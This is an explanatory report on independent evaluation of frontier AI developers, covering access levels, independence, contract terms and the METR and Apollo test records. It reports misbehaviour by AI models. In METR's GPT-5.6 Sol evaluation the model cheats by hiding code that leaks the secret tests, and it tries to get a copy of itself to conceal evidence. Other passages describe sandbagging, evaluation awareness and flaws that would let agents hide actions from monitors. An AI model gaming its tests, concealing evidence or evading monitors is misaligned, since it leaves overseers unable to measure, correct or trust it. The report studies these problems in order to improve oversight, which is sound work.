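# Independent evaluators in AI developers' safety programmes: participation, access and withdrawal

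## Outside evaluation of AI developers and the dispute over taking part

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test those models before releasing them. Some also invite outside organisations to test the models or to check the developer's own safety work. OpenAI has done so since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. Two of the best-known outside evaluators are METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their developers or work against them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that lobbies for independent checks on AI, put the number of outside evaluators worldwide at a few dozen.

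Outside evaluation of AI developers is mostly voluntary. The developer decides whether to be evaluated, whom to ask and how much access to give, and the evaluator decides whether those terms are good enough. People who work on AI safety disagree, sometimes bitterly, about the evaluator's decision.

Evaluators usually examine a model. They give it tasks or scenarios and study its responses to find out what it can do (such as carry out a cyberattack) or how it behaves (such as whether it lies or does things nobody asked for). Evaluators have also examined a developer's risk report, the company's own written argument about how much risk its models pose. They have investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and they have reviewed company practices, such as how a developer monitors AI agents working on its own systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*,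 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field as it stood in December 2025 and found that assessors paid heavy attention to models and comparatively little to governance or safety culture.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the fullest description by a developer of how it uses outside evaluators. Some run their own tests on early versions of a model. Others are subject experts, such as biologists, who try the model on realistic tasks and score how much it helped. A smaller group reviews OpenAI's methods without repeating the experiments. OpenAI used this kind of review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish, when it tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous. Few organisations outside the large developers could have run that experiment, so reviewers spent several weeks examining OpenAI's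 evidence. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response and recorded which recommendations it rejected and why.

Evaluators work under contracts that outsiders seldom see, though OpenAI, unusually, has published excerpts from its own. OpenAI's evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. They keep the right to use their work for research and non-commercial publication, but must first submit it to OpenAI for written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any unreleased model and anything the evaluator discovers by using it; another excerpt adds the terms of the contract itself. An evaluator who found something alarming in an unreleased model would therefore need OpenAI's consent before telling the public. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit refusals to those grounds.

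Outside evaluation of AI developers is quite different from a financial audit, in which an accredited auditor checks a company's accounts against a fixed standard. Brundage and colleagues think nothing comparable exists yet for frontier AI, and METR has said it was not acting as an auditor in its early tests.

### What a developer can grant or withhold

A developer can give outside evaluators five things: access to models, internal information, access to staff, time, and the right to publish. It may grant some freely and restrict others, so a phrase like "deep access" is vague unless the writer specifies which of the five it covers.

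Model access ranges from typing questions into a chat window to inspecting the numbers inside the network. Internal information includes what the training data contains, what the company's own tests found and how its safeguards work. Access to staff matters because documents cover only what someone thought to write down. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots."

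SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. NPR reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule and then got four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of independent evaluations, such work often needs 20 business days or more.

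*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale that combines model access, information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Example of what an evaluator could discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Queries to the model, to versions without safety training and to checkpoints (versions saved during training); the model's written reasoning | The model's standing instructions, broad facts about training data, a description of the safeguards, the developer's statements about its own test results | At least 20 business days | Whether a model that fails a dangerous task lacks the skill or is refusing |
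| AL2, "grey-box" | Retraining on the evaluator's own data; the probability of each output; the scores of safety filters | Detailed accounts of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | A harmful ability that prompting does not bring out but some retraining does |
| AL3, "white-box" | The model's internal activity, and the signals used to train it | Full internal test reports and transcripts; a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | A hidden backdoor, or internal signs that the model is underperforming on purpose |

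To measure how often a model does some rare thing, an evaluator with black-box access (AL1) has to run it many times and count. An evaluator who can also see the output probabilities (AL2) can estimate the rate from far fewer runs. Backdoors are harder to detect because a model with one behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. Nobody can try every possible input, so an evaluator who sees only outputs will probably miss the backdoor, while one who can look inside the network (AL3) has at least a chance of finding it.

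Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Output probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator's notes on how to get past a safety filter would be useful to criminals if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues judge that existing technical and legal safeguards can deal with most of these risks at AL2, which they consider clearly within developers' reach. Their case for AL3 is weaker because it rests on research with models whose weights anyone can download, and in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. OpenAI moved closer to this in November, when it signed an agreement with Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own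 researchers.

One kind of access does not make up for the lack of another. A full description of the training data will not reveal a backdoor to someone who can only send queries, and a thousand pages of internal reports are of little use to a team with four days. However good SecureBio's access to Astra was, it had less time for its evaluation than even AL1 specifies. The scale also leaves out access to staff and freedom to publish, so an evaluator could have everything in the bottom row of the table but never speak to an employee and be forbidden to tell anyone what it found.

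### Kinds of independence

"Independent", like "access", is a loose term. An evaluator may be independent in its selection, funding, methods, conclusions or publications, but hardly any evaluator is independent in all five.

Developers have the most control when choosing evaluators. OpenAI chose the four organisations it announced as assessors in November 2026, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual team members. A company that can choose its evaluator can look for a lenient one, which is why Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement.

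METR is more financially independent than most evaluators because it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. However, it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies, because it works with unreleased models and uses companies' products without paying for all the computing power. Other evaluators accept money. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, some of whom decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator's income comes directly from the company under review. Evaluators with deep access can also have weak financial independence. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access like an employee's. At the time, Accenture had a separate business relationship with Anthropic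 to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies.

Independence of method means that the evaluator chooses what to test and how. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators who measure a model's capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, because a model can look weaker than it is when the software around it is poor. This is probably good advice, but it also lets the developer shape the test. A subtler threat is that a developer who can read the test questions can prepare its next model for them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy from the developer because their results are hard to trust without it. OpenAI says that, where needed, it will keep no record of an evaluator's queries.

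An evaluator that reaches its own conclusions may not be free to publish them. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026), OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

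Conversely, an organisation can get public credit for an evaluation that it could not have run alone. In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in an international exercise to test AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Its researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili, and are listed as authors on the report, but the record does not show Kenya running a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to distinguish taking part from having authority. The paper also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computers, funding and model access behind it never had more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the projects' circumstances are very different from those of a San Francisco laboratory, but METR and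 Apollo depend on developers for model access in much the same way.

### The case for taking part and the case against

Supporters of taking part argue that the most important facts about a frontier model are seldom public, including how it behaved in training, what it does without its safeguards, and how the company uses it internally before outsiders have heard of it. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time, partly because developers may keep certain dangerous systems for their own use. Staff can see this information, but they work under commercial pressure, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. Governments could send their own experts, but most have trouble hiring and keeping enough of them. An evaluator who works with several developers can also carry a good safety practice from one to the next. On this view, an evaluator who stays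 away to avoid complicity leaves the company to assess itself and gives up the chance to get a flaw fixed before it hurts someone.

The July pilot at OpenAI is good evidence for this. METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Nobody with an ordinary customer account could have examined that system. OpenAI told the evaluators that it has since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

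Sceptics argue that an outside evaluation can mislead readers even if nobody lies. If the developer picks the questions and the evidence, an honest evaluator can report accurately on what it saw, and the developer can then announce that independent experts have assessed its models. Readers cannot see the contract, the questions that nobody asked or the passages that the company removed, so they come away more reassured than the evidence warrants. A more respected evaluator makes this worse, because readers trust its reputation. Reassurance is also part of what developers say they want. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, writes that such assessments may help to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims".

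Dependence makes this worse over time, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited to test the next model has a reason to go easy on this one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Sceptics can also argue that if invited evaluation stands in for law, evaluators who accept poor terms help to prevent better ones. In September 2026 six large technology companies signed a White House document in which they promised voluntary steps, including work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The document also indicated that the government would not regulate for now. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors but warn of "compliance theater" where no public authority oversees them.

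To some extent the two sides are answering different questions. Supporters care about what the evaluator learns and gets fixed, while sceptics care about what everyone else is entitled to believe afterwards. Both can be right about the same evaluation. This seems true of the July pilot, which found real flaws but left the public unable to tell what OpenAI had cut. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a developer would offer better terms if evaluators refused to take part, or would find more compliant evaluators or do without. There is little direct evidence on that. Evaluators can address some of the sceptics' complaint more easily by publishing the conditions they worked under. SecureBio did so for Astra, and its account shows how little time it had.

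### Research without an invitation

Someone persuaded by the sceptics can still test AI models by opening an account. Uninvited researchers have found many ways around models' safety measures, such as writing requests in languages with little training data. They choose their own questions and publish what they like. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls evaluators under contract "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for researchers outside such contracts. By that definition, most of the organisations in this dispute would not count as third-party.

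In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues explained on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited independent evaluation of their models. A company could close a researcher's account, or sue under American laws against computer intrusion and breaking digital locks. Several companies already protected people who reported ordinary security holes, such as a way into someone else's account, but not people who showed that a model would produce dangerous or biased material.

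The group published an open letter asking developers for two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, was a promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The second, a technical safe harbour, was a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such research. To prevent criminals from gaining protection by claiming to be researchers, the proposal made protection depend on whether the person had in fact kept to the law and the disclosure rules, which a court could judge afterwards. The group conceded that suspensions were harder to handle, because a company has to decide about an account before it knows who is behind it, and suggested that independent third parties help review such cases.

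The letter partly succeeded. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Freedom to Tinker reported that speakers at an October 2024 workshop of Stanford, MIT and Princeton researchers were still calling for safe harbours, and so was the Stanford group in March 2025. Brundage and colleagues recommended them again in January 2026, so developers had evidently not made an industry-wide commitment.

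Even full protection would not have replaced invited evaluation. A researcher with a public account can test a model only after its release, with the developer's safeguards in place and often with a limit on queries. If the model refuses a dangerous request, the researcher may be unable to tell whether the model could have carried it out.

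## Tests of unreleased models by METR and Apollo Research

OpenAI and Anthropic have often let METR and Apollo Research test models before release, usually starting a few days or weeks ahead, while researchers without an invitation have to wait until the model is out. The evaluators use the model through an API, the same kind of connection that programmers use to build products on it. They write up their results, and the developer normally publishes a summary in the system card, a long document about the model's abilities and safety that is released with it.

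Apollo mostly tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Apollo and METR both depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic. In METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, twelve of the fifteen evaluation reports come from partnerships with these two companies. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists sixteen assessments between August 2024 and July 2026, of which twelve were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta.

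### The first pilots, and what METR said they were not

In early 2023, the team that later became METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude while it was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Some people took this work for an audit, and METR eventually clarified that it had audited neither model. It described the tests as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would affect the decision to release either model.

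METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on examples of its own), and it never had the released version, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

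METR worried about accidentally making the companies look safer. It wanted to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw all the large developers and would speak up if something very alarming happened. The 2023 agreements might not have allowed it to speak up. METR had few staff at the time and could not promise thorough tests at short notice, but it considered the companies' reluctance to share access and information the bigger obstacle.

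### How long evaluators get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, compiles published figures on how long outside evaluators had with each model. An AI model collected much of the data and miclchen only spot-checked it, so the figures may contain errors. The 2024 and 2025 rows below rely on this post, and the later rows rely on what METR and Anthropic published.

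| Release | Evaluator | Model and version tested | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | METR | o1-mini and o1-preview | 12 days and 6 days |
| February 2025 | METR | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Most of the work in one week |
| February 2025 | METR | GPT-4.5, an earlier checkpoint | 7 days |
| April 2025 | METR | o3 and o4-mini | Three weeks by METR's account, 15 days by OpenAI's |
| August 2025 | METR | GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking) | Three weeks |
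| September 2025 | Apollo | Claude Sonnet 4.5, a snapshot | Less than a week |
| November 2025 | METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Two weeks |
| February 2026 | Apollo | Claude Opus 4.6, an early checkpoint and one more | No figure; first checkpoint arrived 12 days before release |
| June 2026 | METR | GPT-5.6 Sol, final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | No figure |
| September 2026 | METR | Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days |

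None of the published test periods reaches the 20 business days that AEF-1 describes as often necessary. The longest was for GPT-5, which METR first received four weeks before release and tested for three weeks. Test periods have not grown much, although the models have become far harder to test. GPT-4 could do programming tasks that take a person about four minutes, while some of METR's current tasks would take a person more than a day. Longer tasks take evaluators more time to build, run and check.

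### The GPT-5 checklist

In January 2025 METR argued that testing before release was not enough to manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before then, for instance if its developer uses it internally or someone steals it. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that summer was therefore more ambitious than its earlier tests. METR tried to judge whether GPT-5, or models that OpenAI might soon develop from it, could lead to a catastrophic loss of human control.

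METR added two checks to its usual tests when it evaluated GPT-5. It had an AI system read the model's written reasoning, which turned up many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. It also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" about how the company had built and used the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

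An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs needs such assurances because very different models can produce the same output. A model that fails a hard programming task may lack the skill, may have the skill but need a tool that OpenAI uses internally and has not shared, or may have learned in training to hide what it can do. Reading the model's reasoning helps, but if the developer has trained the model not to write down incriminating thoughts, their absence is very weak evidence that the model is not hiding anything. Another week of testing might not show which explanation is right. The developer knows how it trained the model, so it makes sense for the evaluator to ask.

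Most of what OpenAI answered about GPT-5 is confidential. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, that November, it published a summary of the assurances it had relied on. OpenAI stated that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities
- it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- it had shared with METR any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically
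- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results
- it was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

The last of these covers the possibility that a model could tamper with the evidence about itself.

METR did not verify the statements independently and assumed for its assessment that they were true. Its conclusion that the model posed low risk therefore depends on OpenAI's honesty and on how much OpenAI's staff knew. "No known evidence" is a weaker assurance if whoever answered had not checked with colleagues. Still, the checklist improves on the 2023 pilots because it replaces vague trust in the developer with a few specific claims, and an OpenAI employee who knew that one of them was false could object to that claim.

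### What OpenAI could remove

METR attached a "Note on independence" to its GPT-5 report. In the corresponding note for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

Readers asked what had been removed from the GPT-5 report during the review. Lucas Sato of METR answered that the redactions covered details and specific language from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought the review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

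There is no particular reason to doubt him, and a list of what is missing is much better than no list. But some of the redactions were in the checklist, which readers would most want to see in full because METR's conclusion depended on it and METR could not verify it. The summary table for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly fixed this. METR wrote that it had received more detail but considered the published version accurate.

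### GPT-5.6 Sol and a measurement that METR did not trust

METR is best known for its "time horizon", which expresses a model's ability as a length of time. METR estimates how long each task in a large set takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. It runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which usually falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. METR estimated it at 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

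The method needs some tasks that are too hard for the model, because only failures pull the curve down. By early 2026 METR was running short of them. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reported that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The confidence interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's David Rein warned on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

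A second problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. METR (2026) had better access for this evaluation than in 2023. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

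METR had to decide how to score these attempts, and its estimate depended almost entirely on the decision.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The values are far apart because the cheating affected long tasks, which largely determine the far end of the curve. The curve drops early if the cheating attempts count as failures, but if they count as successes, it hardly drops within the range of the tasks, and METR has to extrapolate far beyond anything it tested. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

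It is hard to say which treatment is right, because stealing the answer doesn't show whether a model could have done the task itself. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so some of the problem may lie in the test. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, but seven months later the same choice changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

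METR published all three values and wrote that it did not consider any of them a robust measurement. This is unusually candid for a document that needed the developer's approval. The standard figure alone would have given readers a very different impression of how much METR knew.

METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. After its own measurement failed, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be correct, but when an outside evaluator depends partly on evidence from the company whose model it is testing, the evaluation is less independent than it appears.

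METR also found Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring, because the cheating and concealment were fairly obvious and OpenAI had caught incidents during its own use of the model and told METR about them. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. But METR pointed out that if the next model misbehaves much less, it may have improved or it may have learned to avoid detection. In one of the incidents, Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thought that a traditional test before release could not determine whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

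In a footnote, METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's review would check for confidential information and not interfere with conclusions about risk. METR had made no changes that it considered problematic, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore cautioned against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight, much as it had with its work on GPT-4. It still supported the arrangement as a way to work out how outside evaluation should function before taking on the added difficulty of a formal oversight relationship.

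### Claude Opus 5.5

Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing it. It used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of the model's reasoning about conceptual arguments.

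METR described the evaluation as preliminary. It did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any specific threshold in its policies, or assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model's goals and behaviour match what its developer intends. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

Anthropic used the result in two places. The summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states the company's own finding that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its development, and adds that external testing was consistent with this. That claim is modest, and the same document includes METR's full text. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), is more of a problem. It names METR and another firm, Frontier Design, as outside testers, and in the next sentence reports that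 Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's best model yet on an internal test of alignment. Both sentences are accurate, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that METR had vouched for the model's alignment, which is roughly the confusion METR had tried to clear up after 2023.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's latest tests of public models and concluded that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were getting harder to measure.

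### Models that recognise a test

Apollo tests for scheming by placing a model in an invented situation, such as one where it could switch off the system that monitors it, and watching what it does. If the model recognises the situation as a test, which AI researchers call evaluation awareness, its good behaviour is hard to interpret. It may behave well because it is trustworthy or because it thinks someone is watching.

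Apollo has repeatedly reported evaluation awareness in models. In September 2025 it found strong evaluation awareness in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. In May 2026 it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed.

Evaluators can tell that a model suspects a test when it says so in its reasoning, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 over three working days and published figures in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, at recognising tests but mentioned them less often. It mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When AISI showed the models pairs of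 conversations and asked which was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 72%, where guessing would give 50%. When shown a single test conversation, Opus 4.6 recognised it 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 12.5%.

Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, then checked whether its behaviour got worse. It concluded that evaluation awareness was probably making the model look modestly better than it would in real use, especially at resisting misuse and harmful instructions. This is Anthropic's own estimate, and outside evaluators would need white-box access, not just an API, to repeat it.

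Evaluation awareness affects some tests more than others. In February 2026 Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex achieved near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research. A model that succeeds at such a task has the ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Evaluation awareness casts much more doubt on reassuring results about what a model is inclined to do. Apollo's 2026 findings on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are of this kind. It found no evidence that either model posed a substantially higher risk from scheming than the models it used for comparison. If a newer model is better at recognising tests than the older ones, the comparison may make it look safer than it is. Apollo raised a similar doubt in July, when it noted that visible misbehaviour was falling and asked whether models were becoming aligned or just getting better at doing what they thought their graders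 would reward.

### Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6

In one case Apollo decided that its test could not support a conclusion. Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and another on Monday, 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday, 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight working days before the release. Neither company has published the exact number of days, though miclchen writes that Apollo has indicated it had less time than the dates suggest.

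The system card contains a summary, co-written and endorsed by Apollo, confirming that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. In preliminary tests Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it thought it was being evaluated. Apollo judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take significant time to develop. It therefore asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

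Apollo's finding of high awareness seems inconsistent with AISI's figure of 2.3%. The two organisations probably used very different scenarios, and one set may be much easier for a model to recognise as a test. If anything, this supports Apollo's decision, since it suggests that the result depended heavily on the test.

Lack of time and the model's evaluation awareness both limited Apollo's testing. Another week with the same scenarios would have produced more transcripts of a model that suspected a test. More time would have helped only if Apollo had used it to develop new scenarios that the model would take for real, or some other way to tell whether its good behaviour was an act. Apollo could not do either in the days it had.

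By declining to give an assessment, Apollo made it much harder for Anthropic to cite its work as reassurance. Apollo could have truthfully written "We found no egregious misalignment" and added a caveat about evaluation awareness. Anthropic could then have reported that an outside evaluator had looked for serious problems and found none, and many readers would have skipped the caveat.

The refusal did not delay the release, and there is no sign that Apollo meant it to. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as well aligned on the basis of other tests, most of them its own. To its credit, it also printed Apollo's explanation and acknowledged that the work had not produced conclusive results. If the system card had not mentioned Apollo, readers would not have known that a specialist evaluator had tried to test the model and found its own methods inadequate.

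Anthropic wrote that it remained interested in testing with Apollo. Over the next five months, Apollo added three OpenAI models and one Meta model to its list, but none from Anthropic. The list includes no reason for this, and there could be an ordinary one, such as a shortage of staff. Apollo's work with OpenAI continued and moved inside the company later in 2026.

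## METR's reviews of risk inside AI companies

In October 2025 METR published its first review of a developer's risk report, which was by Anthropic. Anthropic has repeatedly let METR read unpublished versions of these reports. In early 2026 METR carried out its own assessment of four companies at once. Both arrangements gave METR information it could not have got by testing a model through an API, such as how the companies trained their models and used them internally.

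When METR published the first review, it pointed out that checking a developer's argument is different from assessing the risk independently. A reviewer starts from the developer's claims and asks whether the evidence supports them, while an assessor chooses the questions, gathers the evidence and builds a separate case. A reviewer can find every step of an argument sound and still miss a danger that the developer didn't think to discuss.

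METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk in all five of its reviews, but it objected to parts of the argument each time.

| Published | Risk under review | Anthropic's rating | METR's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, not negligible | The models might hide bad motives without ever writing them down |
| March 2026 | Harmful misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, not negligible | Evaluation awareness may have weakened Anthropic's tests |
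| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automating research | Very low | Anthropic's evidence did not establish the rating |
| October 2026 | Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Low | Weaknesses in Anthropic's method |
| November 2026 | Automated research, models as of 15 July | Low | The models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

### The first review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act against the company's wishes in ways that led to a later catastrophe, for instance by corrupting a future model's training data. It concluded that the risk was very low. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

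METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access Anthropic gave it. On 20 August a small METR team received an unredacted draft of the report, with the passages Anthropic planned to remove marked. Anthropic also shared a critical review by an internal team, samples from its alignment tests and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. METR could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel, and Anthropic let METR ask Apollo what it had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4.

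METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, much as OpenAI had for GPT-5, and this time also tried to check the answers. METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers and so could not simply repeat them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication METR had managed only one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistencies but was too small a sample to establish much.

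METR's written follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which would have made that reasoning better evidence of the model's intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR later attributed the original answer to miscommunication inside the company. A developer can evidently give a false assurance in good faith, and METR's question was enough to expose this one because Anthropic was willing to look again.

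Anthropic addressed many of METR's other criticisms. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. METR's main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 might have learned to conceal misaligned motives almost instinctively, without needing to reason about it in writing. METR thought this unlikely and did not think it made sabotage a significant risk.

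Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it was removing from its own report. METR considered four questions:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
- whether the removals struck a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
- whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report

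METR read the removed text, judged the removals small and reasonable, and did not think they hid a problem. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. The removals mostly concerned training methods and differences between models. The only removed details that mattered to METR's assessment were some differences between Opus 4 and 4.1 and estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. METR could not verify these estimates directly. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic mentioned in the public version that it had shared such an estimate.

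METR's own review needed to pass a publication check by Anthropic, which changed nothing.

METR acknowledged in October 2025 that it had assumed good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. A developer could give false answers on the checklist or leave an awkward document out of the folder, and METR would have had only one interview and a Slack channel to catch this. METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic said it had received no reports of relevant violations of its safety policy, but this was also an assurance from the company under review.

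### A conclusion that the evidence did not support

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Apollo had declined to assess a few weeks earlier. METR shared some of Apollo's doubts. It thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, and it had noticed some minor misbehaviour that the tests missed. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is sensible to use, but it isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

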